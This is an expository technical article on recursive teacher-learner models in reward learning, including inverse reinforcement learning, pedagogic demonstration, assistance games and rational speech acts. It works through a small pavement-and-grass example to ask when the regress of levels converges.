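# Recursive theory-of-mind models of teachers and learners, and whether their regress converges

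## What the regress is and where it arises in reward learning

A recursive theory-of-mind model describes two parties who each predict the other by modelling the other's model of them. In psychology, "theory of mind" means attributing beliefs and goals to someone else. In reward learning, the two parties are a person with a goal and a machine that has to infer that goal from the person's behaviour. The machine can treat the behaviour as ordinary action or as teaching. If it treats it as teaching, the meaning of an action depends on what the person expects the machine to conclude from it, which in turn depends on how the machine interprets actions. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, in which the robot has a belief about the person's goal, the person has a belief about the robot's belief, the robot has a belief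 about that one, and so on. Anyone building such a learner must either cut the hierarchy off at some level or find a level beyond which nothing changes.

### Learning a reward from behaviour

A reward function assigns numbers to situations or courses of action, with higher numbers for better ones. A policy gives the action to take in each situation, or a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

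The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration at all, and plenty of less silly rewards usually fit too. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by looking at probability distributions over whole paths. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average behaviour on some list of features (miles of interstate, number of left turns), they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further preferences. It has a simple form:

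P(path | reward) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The learner looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated paths most probable. Later versions often multiply the reward by a rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks paths uniformly at random, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best paths.

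Ziebart and colleagues built the model to predict taxi drivers' routes. They collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route covered about 79% of the distance the driver actually took, against 72% for a model that assumed the fastest route. The drivers were trying to get somewhere and had little reason to pick a street for what a researcher might later conclude from it. The formula also leaves out the path's effect on an observer, because its exponent contains only the path's reward. A demonstrator who acts well by the true reward and ignores what a watcher will conclude is the literal teacher, or T0. A learner who infers the reward by assuming that the demonstrator is T0 is the literal learner, or L0.

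The assumption is reasonable for taxi data, but it has since been applied too widely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still teaches the maximum-entropy model as a response to the ambiguity of IRL, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it in its standard form. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same exponential rule can cover comparisons between two behaviours, physical corrections, and use of the off switch. A person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over "do nothing", so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. Instructions in words are a partial exception. The options are utterances, and the model values each one by the behaviours that literally fit it, so it already contains a simple listener.

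Reward learning of this sort is also used with language models, as Sun (2025) reviews in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish 4,000 demonstration answers from a model's own answers and used the classifier's score as a reward. Adding this to ordinary fine-tuning raised the win rate against the original model from 79.0% to 85.8%. Although the title refers to humans, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1. The method treats them as samples of good answers and does not account for the possibility that someone chose an example to make a point.

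### The pavement example

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A person walks to a goal while a robot watches. The robot knows that the pavement is fine to walk on but not whether the grass is fine or harmful, and it starts with a probability of 1/2 for each possibility. The person can demonstrate either walking on the pavement or walking on the grass.

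If the grass is fine, the two routes are equally good and T0 takes each with probability 1/2. If the grass is harmful, T0 always takes the pavement. (This is the exponential formula with β very large.) Suppose the robot sees the person on the pavement. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how probable it made the observation:

P(harmful | pavement) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

So L0 assigns probability 2/3 to "harmful" and 1/3 to "fine". If the person had walked on the grass, L0 would have been certain it was fine, because T0 never walks on harmful grass.

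However rational the demonstrator is, L0's belief that the grass is harmful cannot exceed 2/3 after seeing pavement. A lower β reduces that belief. With a penalty of 2 for harmful grass and β = 1, T0 keeps to the pavement 88% of the time when the grass is harmful, and L0's belief after seeing pavement is about 64%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) prove the general result in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* and call the limit an inference ceiling. The ceiling appears whenever the best action under one goal is also one of several equally good actions under another.

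If the robot begins with probability b on "harmful", seeing the person walk on the pavement once can raise that probability to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below 1/3. In that case the robot still rates the grass as probably fine, even though the person has done the only thing that someone avoiding harmful grass could do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work through the same arithmetic in a block-building task with two possible target shapes. If the person wants the shape that has only one best next move, and the robot starts with more than 2/3 on the other shape, no move the person can make will stop the robot from building the wrong one.

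The number also depends on how one counts the options. T0 takes the pavement half the time on harmless grass because the example has exactly two routes. If the robot's list had nine ways across the grass and one along the pavement, T0 would take the pavement one time in ten, and seeing it do so would push L0's estimate to 10/11. Ziebart and colleagues encountered a related problem. Their model gives three equally good routes a probability of one third each, while a model that chooses turn by turn can give them 50%, 25% and 25%, because it divides probability at each junction. A builder should settle the list of options before considering levels, since every higher level depends on it.

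### How the regress starts

Suppose now that the person knows how L0 interprets a walk, and that the grass is fine to walk on. The two routes are equally good, but taking the pavement would leave the robot two-thirds convinced of something false, while taking the grass would show it the truth at once. A person who cares what the robot learns will therefore walk on the grass. This person is the pedagogic teacher, T1, who chooses behaviour for its effect on L0.

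But a robot that expects T1 should treat the pavement as stronger evidence of harm than L0 does, because T1 would have used the grass if it were fine. If T1 *always* uses the grass when the grass is fine, the evidence is conclusive. The pragmatic learner, L1, draws this inference by assuming that the demonstrator is T1. A further teacher, T2, can then choose walks for their effect on L1, a further learner can interpret T2, and the definitions set no stopping point. In general, Lk models Tk, and Tk+1 models Lk.

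Papers number these levels differently, which makes their results harder to compare. "R1" is the pragmatic learner in one paper below and the literal learner in the other.

| Level | In the pavement example | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0, literal teacher | Grass fine: either route, 1/2 each. Grass harmful: pavement | Literal human, H0 | Solipsistic human expert, H0 |
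| L0, literal learner | Sees pavement: harmful 2/3 | Literal robot, R0 | Naïve robot learner, R1 |
| T1, pedagogic teacher | Grass fine: grass. Grass harmful: pavement | Pedagogic human, H1 | Pedagogic human user, H2 |
| L1, pragmatic learner | Sees pavement: harmful, with certainty | Pedagogic robot, R1 | Pragmatic robot helper, R3 |

People act differently when they are showing someone a task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which sixty people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their path. For the two goals where the direction of approach could help a watcher, the second group approached from the more informative side on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group. In a second experiment, the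 grid had coloured tiles that were either safe or lost people points. Those who were showing the task took detours through the safe colours and sometimes looped back over them, while those who were only doing it took efficient routes.

The same thing happens with software that learns preferences. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024) gave 750 people a music player and told different groups different things about its algorithm. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Nearly half of the participants reported behaving strategically on the platforms they use, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

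*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews studies of people teaching robots and reports cases in which people modified and exaggerated their demonstrations even though the robot only looked responsive and learned nothing. So T0 is a poor description of many people who know that something is learning from them. T1 may not be a good description either, because a detour through safe tiles shows that someone has a watcher in mind but not what sort of watcher they imagine.

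### The game behind it

The person has a reason to take trouble to teach the robot, because the person bears the loss when the robot makes mistakes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this situation as CIRL, now usually called an assistance game. It is a common-payoff game, in which a person and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward that determines it. The robot knows which rewards are possible and how likely each one is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person's actions therefore both earn reward and signal what the reward is.

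The pavement example becomes an assistance game once the robot has to act after watching. It might walk somewhere itself, with the quality of its walk as the shared payoff, or report a guess about the grass, with its accuracy as the payoff.

A best response is the policy that does best against a given policy of the other player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to a person who acts as if no robot existed, but that in some games, acting that way is not the person's best response to a robot running IRL. The second result starts the regress, and their example shows that this result holds even when the person must give up some reward to teach.

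In the example, a person makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so T0 makes two staples. The robot, which assumes the person acts as T0 and starts with all preferences equally likely, infers a strong liking for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. Had the person made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The person would have lost 0.02 on their own items and gained 4.1 on the robot's. The same calculation favours making one of each whenever the value of a paperclip is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, while T0 makes one of each only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations suited to fast learning, which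 violates the algorithm's assumption about them.

The robot can respond to that breach, the person can respond to the robot's response, and each exchange adds one more round to the hierarchy. A fixed point is a pair of teacher and learner policies that a further round leaves unchanged, so a designer who had one would not need to choose how many rounds to model. Fisac and colleagues call a fixed point a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium when the person acts with the learner's inference in mind and the learner interprets the person accordingly.

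A builder first has to find out whether the rounds lead to a fixed point, since the policies might instead keep changing indefinitely. If they do settle, the builder needs to know where, because a game can have more than one fixed point, and the same walk can mean different things at each. Even then, a learner that relies on the recursion may not infer the right reward from real people, who may not reason as the model assumes. Milli and Dragan argue that L0 is the safer choice when the person's level is unknown.

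## Writing down the recursion: starting level, response rule and payoff

Programming the recursion requires deciding where it starts, how strictly each party responds to the other, what the teacher is trying to achieve, and which levels each party expects to meet. Research on language, teaching and games offers several standard answers, and the choice changes the numbers even in the pavement example.

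One notation covers them all. Write r for a reward and d for a demonstration. Tk(d | r) is the probability that the level-k teacher gives demonstration d when the true reward is r, and Lk(r | d) is the probability that the level-k learner assigns to r after seeing d. The learner's step is nearly always Bayes' rule, with the teacher's policy as the likelihood:

Lk(r | d) = Tk(d | r) P(r) / Σ Tk(d | r′) P(r′)

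Here P(r) is the learner's belief before the demonstration, and the sum runs over all possible rewards r′. In the formulas below, ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to one. The models differ mainly in the teacher's step and in how the recursion begins.

### The starting level

Work on demonstrations usually starts from the literal teacher. Ho and colleagues built their model in steps they named doing, observing and showing, which are T0, L0 and T1. Models of language usually start from a literal listener instead. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the best-known family, rational speech acts. They showed people three objects and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". Their literal listener considers only which objects the word is true of. In the notation above:

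L0(r | d) ∝ fits(d, r) P(r)

Tk+1(d | r) ∝ exp(α × [log Lk(r | d) − cost(d)])

The function fits(d, r) is 1 if word d is true of object r and 0 if not, cost(d) is the effort of saying d, and α is the speaker's rationality parameter. This first listener is not derived from a teacher T0, so "truth-table learner" is a better name for it than L0.

Both starts come from the same table of ones and zeros. In the pavement example, a walk on the pavement fits either reward, and a walk on the grass fits only "fine":

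| | Grass fine | Grass harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks on pavement | 1 | 1 |
| Person walks on grass | 1 | 0 |

Scaling each column to sum to one gives T0. Scaling the rows of T0 gives L0, which assigns 1/3 to "fine" after seeing the pavement. Scaling the rows of the original table instead gives the truth-table learner, which assigns 1/2 and so learns nothing from the walk on the pavement. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, note that the iteration can begin with either the teacher or the learner.

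*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) explains the difference between the two. A learner may assume that someone picked an example at random from all those available and then labelled it, in which case every hypothesis that fits the example gains equally. Or it may assume that someone picked at random from only the examples that fit the true hypothesis, which favours hypotheses that few examples fit. T0 chooses among fitting routes, as in the second case, so "harmful" gains because only one route fits it.

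For words, the recursion can sensibly start from a truth table, since both parties know the meanings in advance. A walk has no such meaning, but the learner can know how a person with a given reward would walk, so the recursion starts from T0, which describes this. The exponential form of T0 can also represent one permissible route as much worse than another, which is impossible in a table of ones and zeros.

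Starting from a player who chooses at random, as game theorists often do, fails in the pavement example. A random walker takes each route half the time whatever the reward, so the learner's belief stays at 1/2. A teacher who cares about that belief then has no reason to prefer either route, and the same holds at every later level. The starting point also matters because the equations can have several solutions, and Shafto and colleagues note that fixing the first teacher is enough to select one.

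### The response rule

Suppose T1 wants L0 to believe the truth. Under a best response, T1 walks on the grass exactly when doing so is harmless, and L1 treats T1's choice of the pavement as proof that walking on the grass does harm.

A soft response makes the better demonstration more likely without making it inevitable. The standard form comes from Bayesian teaching, the model of Shafto and colleagues:

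T(d | r) ∝ L(r | d)^α

L(r | d) ∝ T(d | r) P(r)

The first line is the speech-act speaker with the cost removed, because exp(α log L) equals L^α. Shafto and colleagues attach no level numbers, since they look for a teacher and a learner that satisfy both lines at once. A builder can also apply the two lines once each, starting from L0, which is certain of "fine" after a walk on the grass. With α = 2:

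T1(pavement | fine) = (1/3)² / ((1/3)² + 1²) = 0.1

L1(fine | pavement) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09

The second denominator includes a 1 because T1 always takes the pavement when the grass is harmful. For other values of α, T1 takes the pavement on fine grass with probability 1/(1 + 3^α), and L1 then gives "fine" a probability of 1/(2 + 3^α).

| Teacher facing L0 | Takes pavement when grass is fine | Next learner's belief in "fine" after pavement | Probability L0 gives the truth, on average |
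|---|---|---|---|
| T0, no teaching | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Soft T1, α = 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Soft T1, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Best-responding T1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The starting point still affects the result after this round. With α = 2, starting from the truth-table learner gives 0.2 and 0.17 instead of 0.1 and 0.09. Someone who adapts speech-act code will therefore get a different learner from someone who extends an IRL program, even if both use the same α.

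Shafto and colleagues prefer the soft rule because strict maximising suits only a teacher who knows exactly which hypotheses the learner considers, what it believed beforehand and how it interprets examples. Strict maximising can also make the learner's update undefined. After one walk on the pavement, the L1 that expects a best response has ruled out "fine" for good, so if the same person then steps onto the grass, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. With α = 2, the same two walks leave L1 correctly certain that the grass is fine.

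The response rule has a parameter, α, that the modeller has to set. Frank and Goodman used α = 1, as did Shafto and colleagues. Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, tuned it to 1.17 on descriptions of coloured squares. An α of 2 therefore describes a more deliberate teacher than any of these values does.

The data fit the lower value well, at least in small games. Frank and Goodman's model of the speaker correlated at 0.98 with people's bets about which word a speaker would use, and the full model correlated at 0.99 with listeners' bets (0.87 after leaving out predictions of 0 and 100). Shafto and colleagues had eighteen students teach the position of a rectangle by marking points. After adjusting for area, 87% of the students' points inside the rectangle were in its corners, where they give the most information about its edges. Random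 choice would have spread the points evenly.

Milli and Dragan assume less about the teacher than either rule does. Their learner gives a best response, but their teacher only has to make an *improving* response, meaning that T1 does at least as well with L0 as T0 does. This allows any amount of human error that doesn't make T1 do worse than T0, so a theorem that requires only this condition covers more people. Every T1 in the table above meets it.

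A soft teacher does not always improve on T0, however. Milli and Dragan mention a common variant, T1(d | r) ∝ exp(L0(r | d)), that puts the probability itself in the exponent where Bayesian teaching has its logarithm. In the pavement example, that teacher walks on *harmful* grass 34% of the time, and the average probability L0 gives the truth falls to 0.61, below what T0 achieves with no teaching. This happens because driving L0's belief in the truth down to zero carries an infinite penalty in logarithms but a penalty of at most one in probabilities. Multiplying the exponent by 1.65 or more restores the improvement. The problem is less severe in Milli and Dragan's own experiments, because there the person also loses points for stepping on a harmful tile.

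### The teacher's payoff

So far T1 has cared only about L0's beliefs. In an assistance game the shared payoff is usually task reward, which depends on what the robot goes on to do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a soft response to that:

Vk(d; r) = Σ Ak(a | d) R(d, a; r)

Tk+1(d | r) ∝ exp(β Vk(d; r))

Ak(a | d) is the probability that the level-k learner takes action a after seeing d, and R is the team's reward for the demonstration and the action together. Values of β and α aren't comparable, because β multiplies a reward while α multiplies the logarithm of a probability.

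In many language experiments, the two payoffs lead to the same behavior. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated speakers who valued the listener's beliefs, the listener's choice of the best action, or the listener's reward. When one object was right and the others were worth nothing, all three speakers behaved identically. Good results from such games therefore don't help a builder choose the payoff for a robot.

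In the pavement example, the choice of payoff matters once the robot has to walk somewhere itself. Suppose first that the robot's two routes, like the person's, are equally good when the grass is fine to walk on. After seeing the person on the pavement, L0 keeps to the pavement and loses nothing, even if it is wrong about the grass. A person who cares only about task reward therefore has no reason to correct it. T1, like T0, takes either route when the grass is fine, so L1 is no better informed than L0.

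The grass is now a shortcut for the robot. Crossing it is worth 1 if the grass is fine and −2 if it is harmful, and staying on the pavement is worth 0. L0 crosses only if it is more than 2/3 sure that the grass is fine. A demonstration on the pavement leaves L0's probability that the grass is fine at 1/3, while a demonstration on the grass makes it certain. When the grass is fine, T1 therefore demonstrates on it, which earns the team a point. A teacher whose payoff is the task reward teaches only what helps the learner do the task better.

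If the harm is only 0.4, L0 crosses whenever it gives "fine" a probability above 0.29. It now crosses after either demonstration, so T1 is again indifferent on fine grass, but this time the indifference leads to harm. When the grass is harmful, the person takes the pavement and L0 crosses anyway. L1 does too, because T1 still takes the pavement half the time on fine grass, which makes the pavement no stronger a warning to L1 than it was to L0. If the person always walked on fine grass, taking the pavement would be a clear warning, but the person gains nothing by doing so when the grass is fine.

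Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid such ties by letting T1 expect a slightly noisy robot. If L0 chooses its route softly with β = 1, it crosses 52% of the time after seeing the person take the pavement and 73% after seeing them walk on the grass, so a person who knows the grass is fine gains 0.21 by walking on it. A best-responding T1 always takes that gain, however small, so L1 can again treat the choice of pavement as proof of harm. A soft T1 needs a β of about 10 to walk on the grass nine times in ten. In their block-building task, when the robot's prior probability for the true goal is below 1/3, the β that the teacher needs grows exponentially with the robot's β. The fix works in theory for perfectly rational teachers, but I would not expect it to work for people whose choices are noisy.

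A teacher who tries to maximise the learner's task reward may also teach things that are false. In another simulation by Sumers and colleagues, a listener chose among three objects whose values depended on colour and shape, and the speaker could send one message about the value of a colour or shape. The speaker who valued accurate beliefs always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. The speaker who valued the listener's reward told the truth 36% of the time. The listener then earned 1.28 in the situation at hand, but only 0.52 when it applied the same message across all the situations it might face. These listeners believed whatever they heard, so exaggerating did not make them doubt the speaker. Even so, a robot that will apply what it learns to other situations needs a model of a teacher who values accuracy, or of one who counts reward over all the later tasks.

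Accuracy also has a drawback as a payoff, because it ignores the effort a demonstration takes. The teacher in Ho and colleagues' model will loop back and forth if looping is informative, and the researchers had to cap path length (at four steps in their first experiment) to keep the list of demonstrations finite. Milli and Dragan's experiments use a compromise in which the person earns the ordinary task reward plus κ times the rise in L0's belief in the true reward. At κ = 0 the person has no reason to teach, and a larger κ justifies longer detours.

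### Which levels each player expects

All the teachers and learners above model exactly one type of partner. In game theory this is level-k reasoning, and Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, gives a clean case. Players pick numbers from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to p times the average. A level-0 player picks 50, and each higher level responds to the level just below:

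choice at level k = 50 × p^k

With p = 2/3, the choices are 50, 33.3, 22.2 and so on towards zero. Nagel also checked the starting point against data. Starting from 100 could not explain the clusters of choices she saw with p = 4/3, since every level would then stay at 100. When the rule is applied to teaching, Lk is the best response to Tk, and Tk+1 is the best response to Lk.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player expect a mixture of all lower levels. The share of level-h players in the population follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, and a level-k player knows the relative shares of the levels below k but ignores everyone else:

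f(h) = e^(−τ) τ^h / h!

gk(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + … + f(k−1)), for h below k

The player then best-responds to that mixture. With τ = 1.5, a value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for many games, a level-2 player expects 40% of opponents to be level-0 and 60% to be level-1. In the guessing game with p = 2/3, this player expects an average of 40 and picks 26.7, while Nagel's level-2 player picks 22.2.

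A learner can hedge in the same way. Suppose it expects T0 with probability 0.4 and a best-responding T1 with probability 0.6. If the grass is fine, it expects the person to take the pavement 0.4 × 1/2 = 20% of the time, so after seeing the person take the pavement it assigns "fine" a probability of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. The L1 that expects only T1 assigns it zero. Because the mixture keeps this probability above zero without a soft response, the learner can still recover if the person later walks on the grass.

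Camerer and colleagues argue that one-level-down beliefs become less accurate as a player's level rises, because a level-10 player expects everyone else to be at level 9. In their model, beliefs approach the true mix of levels as k grows, and further thinking eventually stops changing anything. They concede that the one-level-down version fits data about as well. That version also doesn't require estimating τ. A τ estimated from guessing games may not hold for people teaching robots.

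The main families combine these choices as follows.

| Family | Starting level | Response rule | Payoff | Partner each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational speech acts | Truth-table listener | Soft speaker, Bayesian listener | Listener's accuracy, less the cost of speaking | One level down |
| Bayesian teaching | Teacher who picks examples at random | Soft teacher, Bayesian learner | Learner's accuracy | The actual partner, at a fixed point |
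| Level-k | Random or obvious choice | Best | Player's own winnings | One level down |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Random choice | Best | Player's own winnings | Poisson mixture of lower levels |
| Milli and Dragan's theorem | T0 | Improving teacher, best-responding learner | Any shared payoff | One level down |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's algorithm | T0 | Soft, then taken to the limit of perfect rationality | Task reward | One level down |

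### Converting the level numbers

Milli and Dragan give a learner the same number as the teacher it models. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac add one at every change of player, so Tk is their H(2k) and Lk is their R(2k+1). Speech-act papers also use both conventions. Hu and colleagues give the pragmatic speaker and the listener who models that speaker the same number, while Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, add one at every change of player. Both speech-act models start from a truth-table listener, so their levels have the same roles as those in the first two papers but not exactly the same probabilities.

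| Role | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Hu and colleagues | Naszádi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | H0 | H0 | recursion starts at l0 | recursion starts at L0 |
| L0 | R0 | R1 | l0 | L0 |
| T1 | H1 | H2 | s1 | S1 |
| L1 | R1 | R3 | l1 | L2 |
| T2 | H2 | H4 | s2 | S3 |

The difference matters when a robot's builder takes an estimate of how deeply people reason from game theory, where each change of player also counts as a step. A person at T1 is thinking about a robot that is thinking about a person, which makes two steps. A robot built as L1 assumes that its user takes both steps.

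## Checking whether the recursion converges

"Convergence" can mean that the payoff settles, that the policies settle, or that the policies settle at the best joint policy. If the policies settle, so does the payoff, but the payoff can settle while the policies keep changing. The policies can also settle on a pair much worse than the best one.

The payoff can settle even if the policies don't. In the version of the pavement example where the robot also has to walk somewhere and its two routes are equally good on harmless grass, best-responding players earn zero at every level. But, as before, the teacher is indifferent between the routes when the grass is harmless. If the code breaks ties at random, the teacher may use the grass at one level and the pavement at the next, and the learner's belief in "harmful" after seeing pavement will jump between 1 and 1/2. A builder who plots only the reward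 will miss these changes.

### Best responses with a shared payoff

Write U(T, L) for the expected payoff when the teacher uses policy T and the learner uses policy L. Each round first replaces the teacher with a best response to the learner, then the learner with a best response to the new teacher. With a common payoff,

U(Tk, Lk) ≤ U(Tk+1, Lk) ≤ U(Tk+1, Lk+1)

The first inequality holds because the teacher could have kept Tk, and the second because the learner could have kept Lk. So no step lowers the payoff.

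For the policies to settle as well, the game must be finite and each player must break ties in favour of its current choice, changing only when another is strictly better. Suppose also that players switch only to deterministic choices. Then every change strictly raises U, so no pair of policies can recur. With finitely many rewards, demonstrations and robot actions, the players can reach only finitely many pairs, so the changes must stop. At that point neither player can gain by changing alone, and the pair is a fixed point. The tie rule also removes the division by zero that strict teachers can cause. If the teacher never uses some demonstration, the learner's response to it does not affect U, so the learner keeps the response it had.

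The proof gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, since ten rewards and ten demonstrations already allow ten billion teacher policies. The pavement example converges after only one round. The payoff is 1 for a correct guess about the grass and 0 for a wrong one. L0 guesses "harmful" after pavement and "fine" after grass, which is right 75% of the time with T0. T1 walks on the grass whenever it is fine, which makes L0's guesses right every time. Nothing changes after that, so the recursion converges in all three senses.

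The convergence guarantee requires both updates to improve the same quantity. Bayes' rule maximises the average *logarithm* of the probability that the learner gives the truth, not the average probability itself. To maximise the average probability, the learner should put all its probability on the more likely hypothesis. A program that pairs a Bayesian learner with a teacher who maximises average probability therefore has no guarantee of converging, and the mismatch is easy to miss because both seem to aim for accuracy.

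The two players can start with different beliefs about how likely harmful grass is. The person knows the true reward and picks the best demonstration for each reward separately, so the calculation doesn't use the person's own prior. The proof holds with the learner's prior, as long as the person can predict what the learner will do.

The recursion can converge to a poor fixed point. In the shortcut version of the example, crossing fine grass gains 1 and crossing harmful grass loses only 0.4, so T1 has no reason to signal and keeps T0's policy. The recursion stops at once, and the robot always crosses, for an average payoff of (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. If the person always walked on fine grass and the robot crossed only after seeing that, the average would be 0.5. The tie rule prevents this improvement here, because a teacher who broke the tie towards the grass would have led L1 to the better policy.

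Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a test for cases in which one round is enough to reach the best joint policy. They compute the value the team could achieve if the robot already knew the goal. A game passes if T1's best actions for different goals never overlap and each of those actions still allows the team to achieve that value. No pair of policies can exceed this value, so a pair that reaches it is optimal, and because the players share a payoff, neither can gain by changing policy alone. The test's running time grows roughly with the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions. The grass-guessing example passes. The paperclip example from earlier fails because many different preferences call for the same pair of items and because the person gives up 0.02 to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that one round may not be optimal in games that fail the test.

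Real teachers and trained robots often improve in small steps instead of jumping to a best response. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, studied such learning in games where a sender with private information chooses a signal and a receiver acts on it. An equilibrium is strict if any change by either player would make that player worse off. They proved that two standard learning methods converge to any strict equilibrium in which each type of sender has its own signal, if learning starts close enough to it. In their experiments, four algorithms reliably found such an equilibrium when it was the only one. When the only equilibrium required randomising, three of the four failed, and the other succeeded from some starting points.

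The guessing version of the pavement example has a strict fixed point, because taking the wrong route causes a wrong guess. The fixed point worth 0.3 is not strict, because the person is indifferent on fine grass. A builder can check strictness by listing each player's alternatives and looking for ties. In a common-payoff game, a tie lets small errors or arbitrary choices in the code change the policies, but it does not put the payoff at risk.

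### A demonstrator who wants the learner to guess wrong

The proof fails when the person and the robot have different payoffs. Suppose the person wants the robot to guess wrong about the grass and does not mind damaging it. L0 treats taking the pavement as a sign that walking on the grass is harmful, so the person takes the pavement when walking on the grass is harmless and walks on the grass when it is harmful. A learner who knows this reverses its interpretation, the person then reverses the signals, and by the third round the person has returned to the first policy.

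| Round | Person's route if grass is fine | Person's route if grass is harmful | Learner's next guess after pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pavement | Grass | Fine |
| 2 | Grass | Pavement | Harmful |
| 3 | Pavement | Grass | Fine |
| 4 | Grass | Pavement | Harmful |

The robot is always right just after its own update and always wrong just after the person's, so neither the payoff nor the policies converge. The game does have a fixed point, in which the person tosses a coin to pick a route, regardless of the grass, and the robot tosses another coin to guess. Best responses that start from L0 never reach it.

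Sarıtas, Gezici and Yüksel (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game*, found the same obstacle when a transmitter picks a signal level for each of two hypotheses, noise is added, and a receiver guesses which hypothesis holds. If the transmitter and receiver have opposite goals under both hypotheses, the transmitter does best by swapping the signals whenever the receiver treats them as informative, so only an uninformative equilibrium remains. If their goals conflict under only one hypothesis, an informative equilibrium exists when the transmitter can send a stronger signal for the hypothesis on which they agree.

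The simultaneous game still has an informative equilibrium when the transmitter and receiver share the same goals but have different priors. If the transmitter must instead commit to a policy that the receiver then sees, even a slight difference in priors or costs can make it optimal to send nothing useful. The simultaneous result is the closer match to an assistance game, because the person normally knows the reward before choosing a demonstration and makes no such commitment.

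### What soft responses maximise

A soft teacher deliberately picks worse demonstrations some of the time, so the proof for best responses does not apply. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, found a different quantity that never falls. They worked with rational speech acts, but the result carries over to any teacher who values the learner's accuracy:

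G(T, L) = H(T) + α × E[log L(r | d) − cost(d)]

H(T) is the entropy of the teacher's choice once the reward is known, averaged over rewards. It is zero for a teacher who always gives the same demonstration for a given reward and highest for one who picks at random. The second term is α times the expected utility. Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that each step of the recursion maximises G over one player's policy while holding the other's fixed, which is called alternating maximisation.

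For the teacher's step, write u(d, r) for log L(r | d) − cost(d), and T\*(d | r) = exp(α u(d, r)) / Z(r) for the soft response. Then for each reward r,

Σ T(d | r) [α u(d, r) − log T(d | r)] = log Z(r) − D(T ‖ T\*)

The left side is that reward's contribution to G. D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far T is from T\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. So the soft response is the policy that maximises G. For the learner's step, H(T) does not depend on the learner, and Bayes' rule maximises the average log probability of the truth. G therefore never falls. Because log probabilities are at most zero and costs are not negative, G also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, so it must converge.

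Zaslavsky and colleagues point out that this guarantees only that the value of G converges, not that the policies do. The same argument applies to a teacher who responds softly to task reward, with β in place of α, if the learner then takes the action with the highest expected reward. It fails if the learner also chooses actions softly, because the learner's step then no longer maximises the sum.

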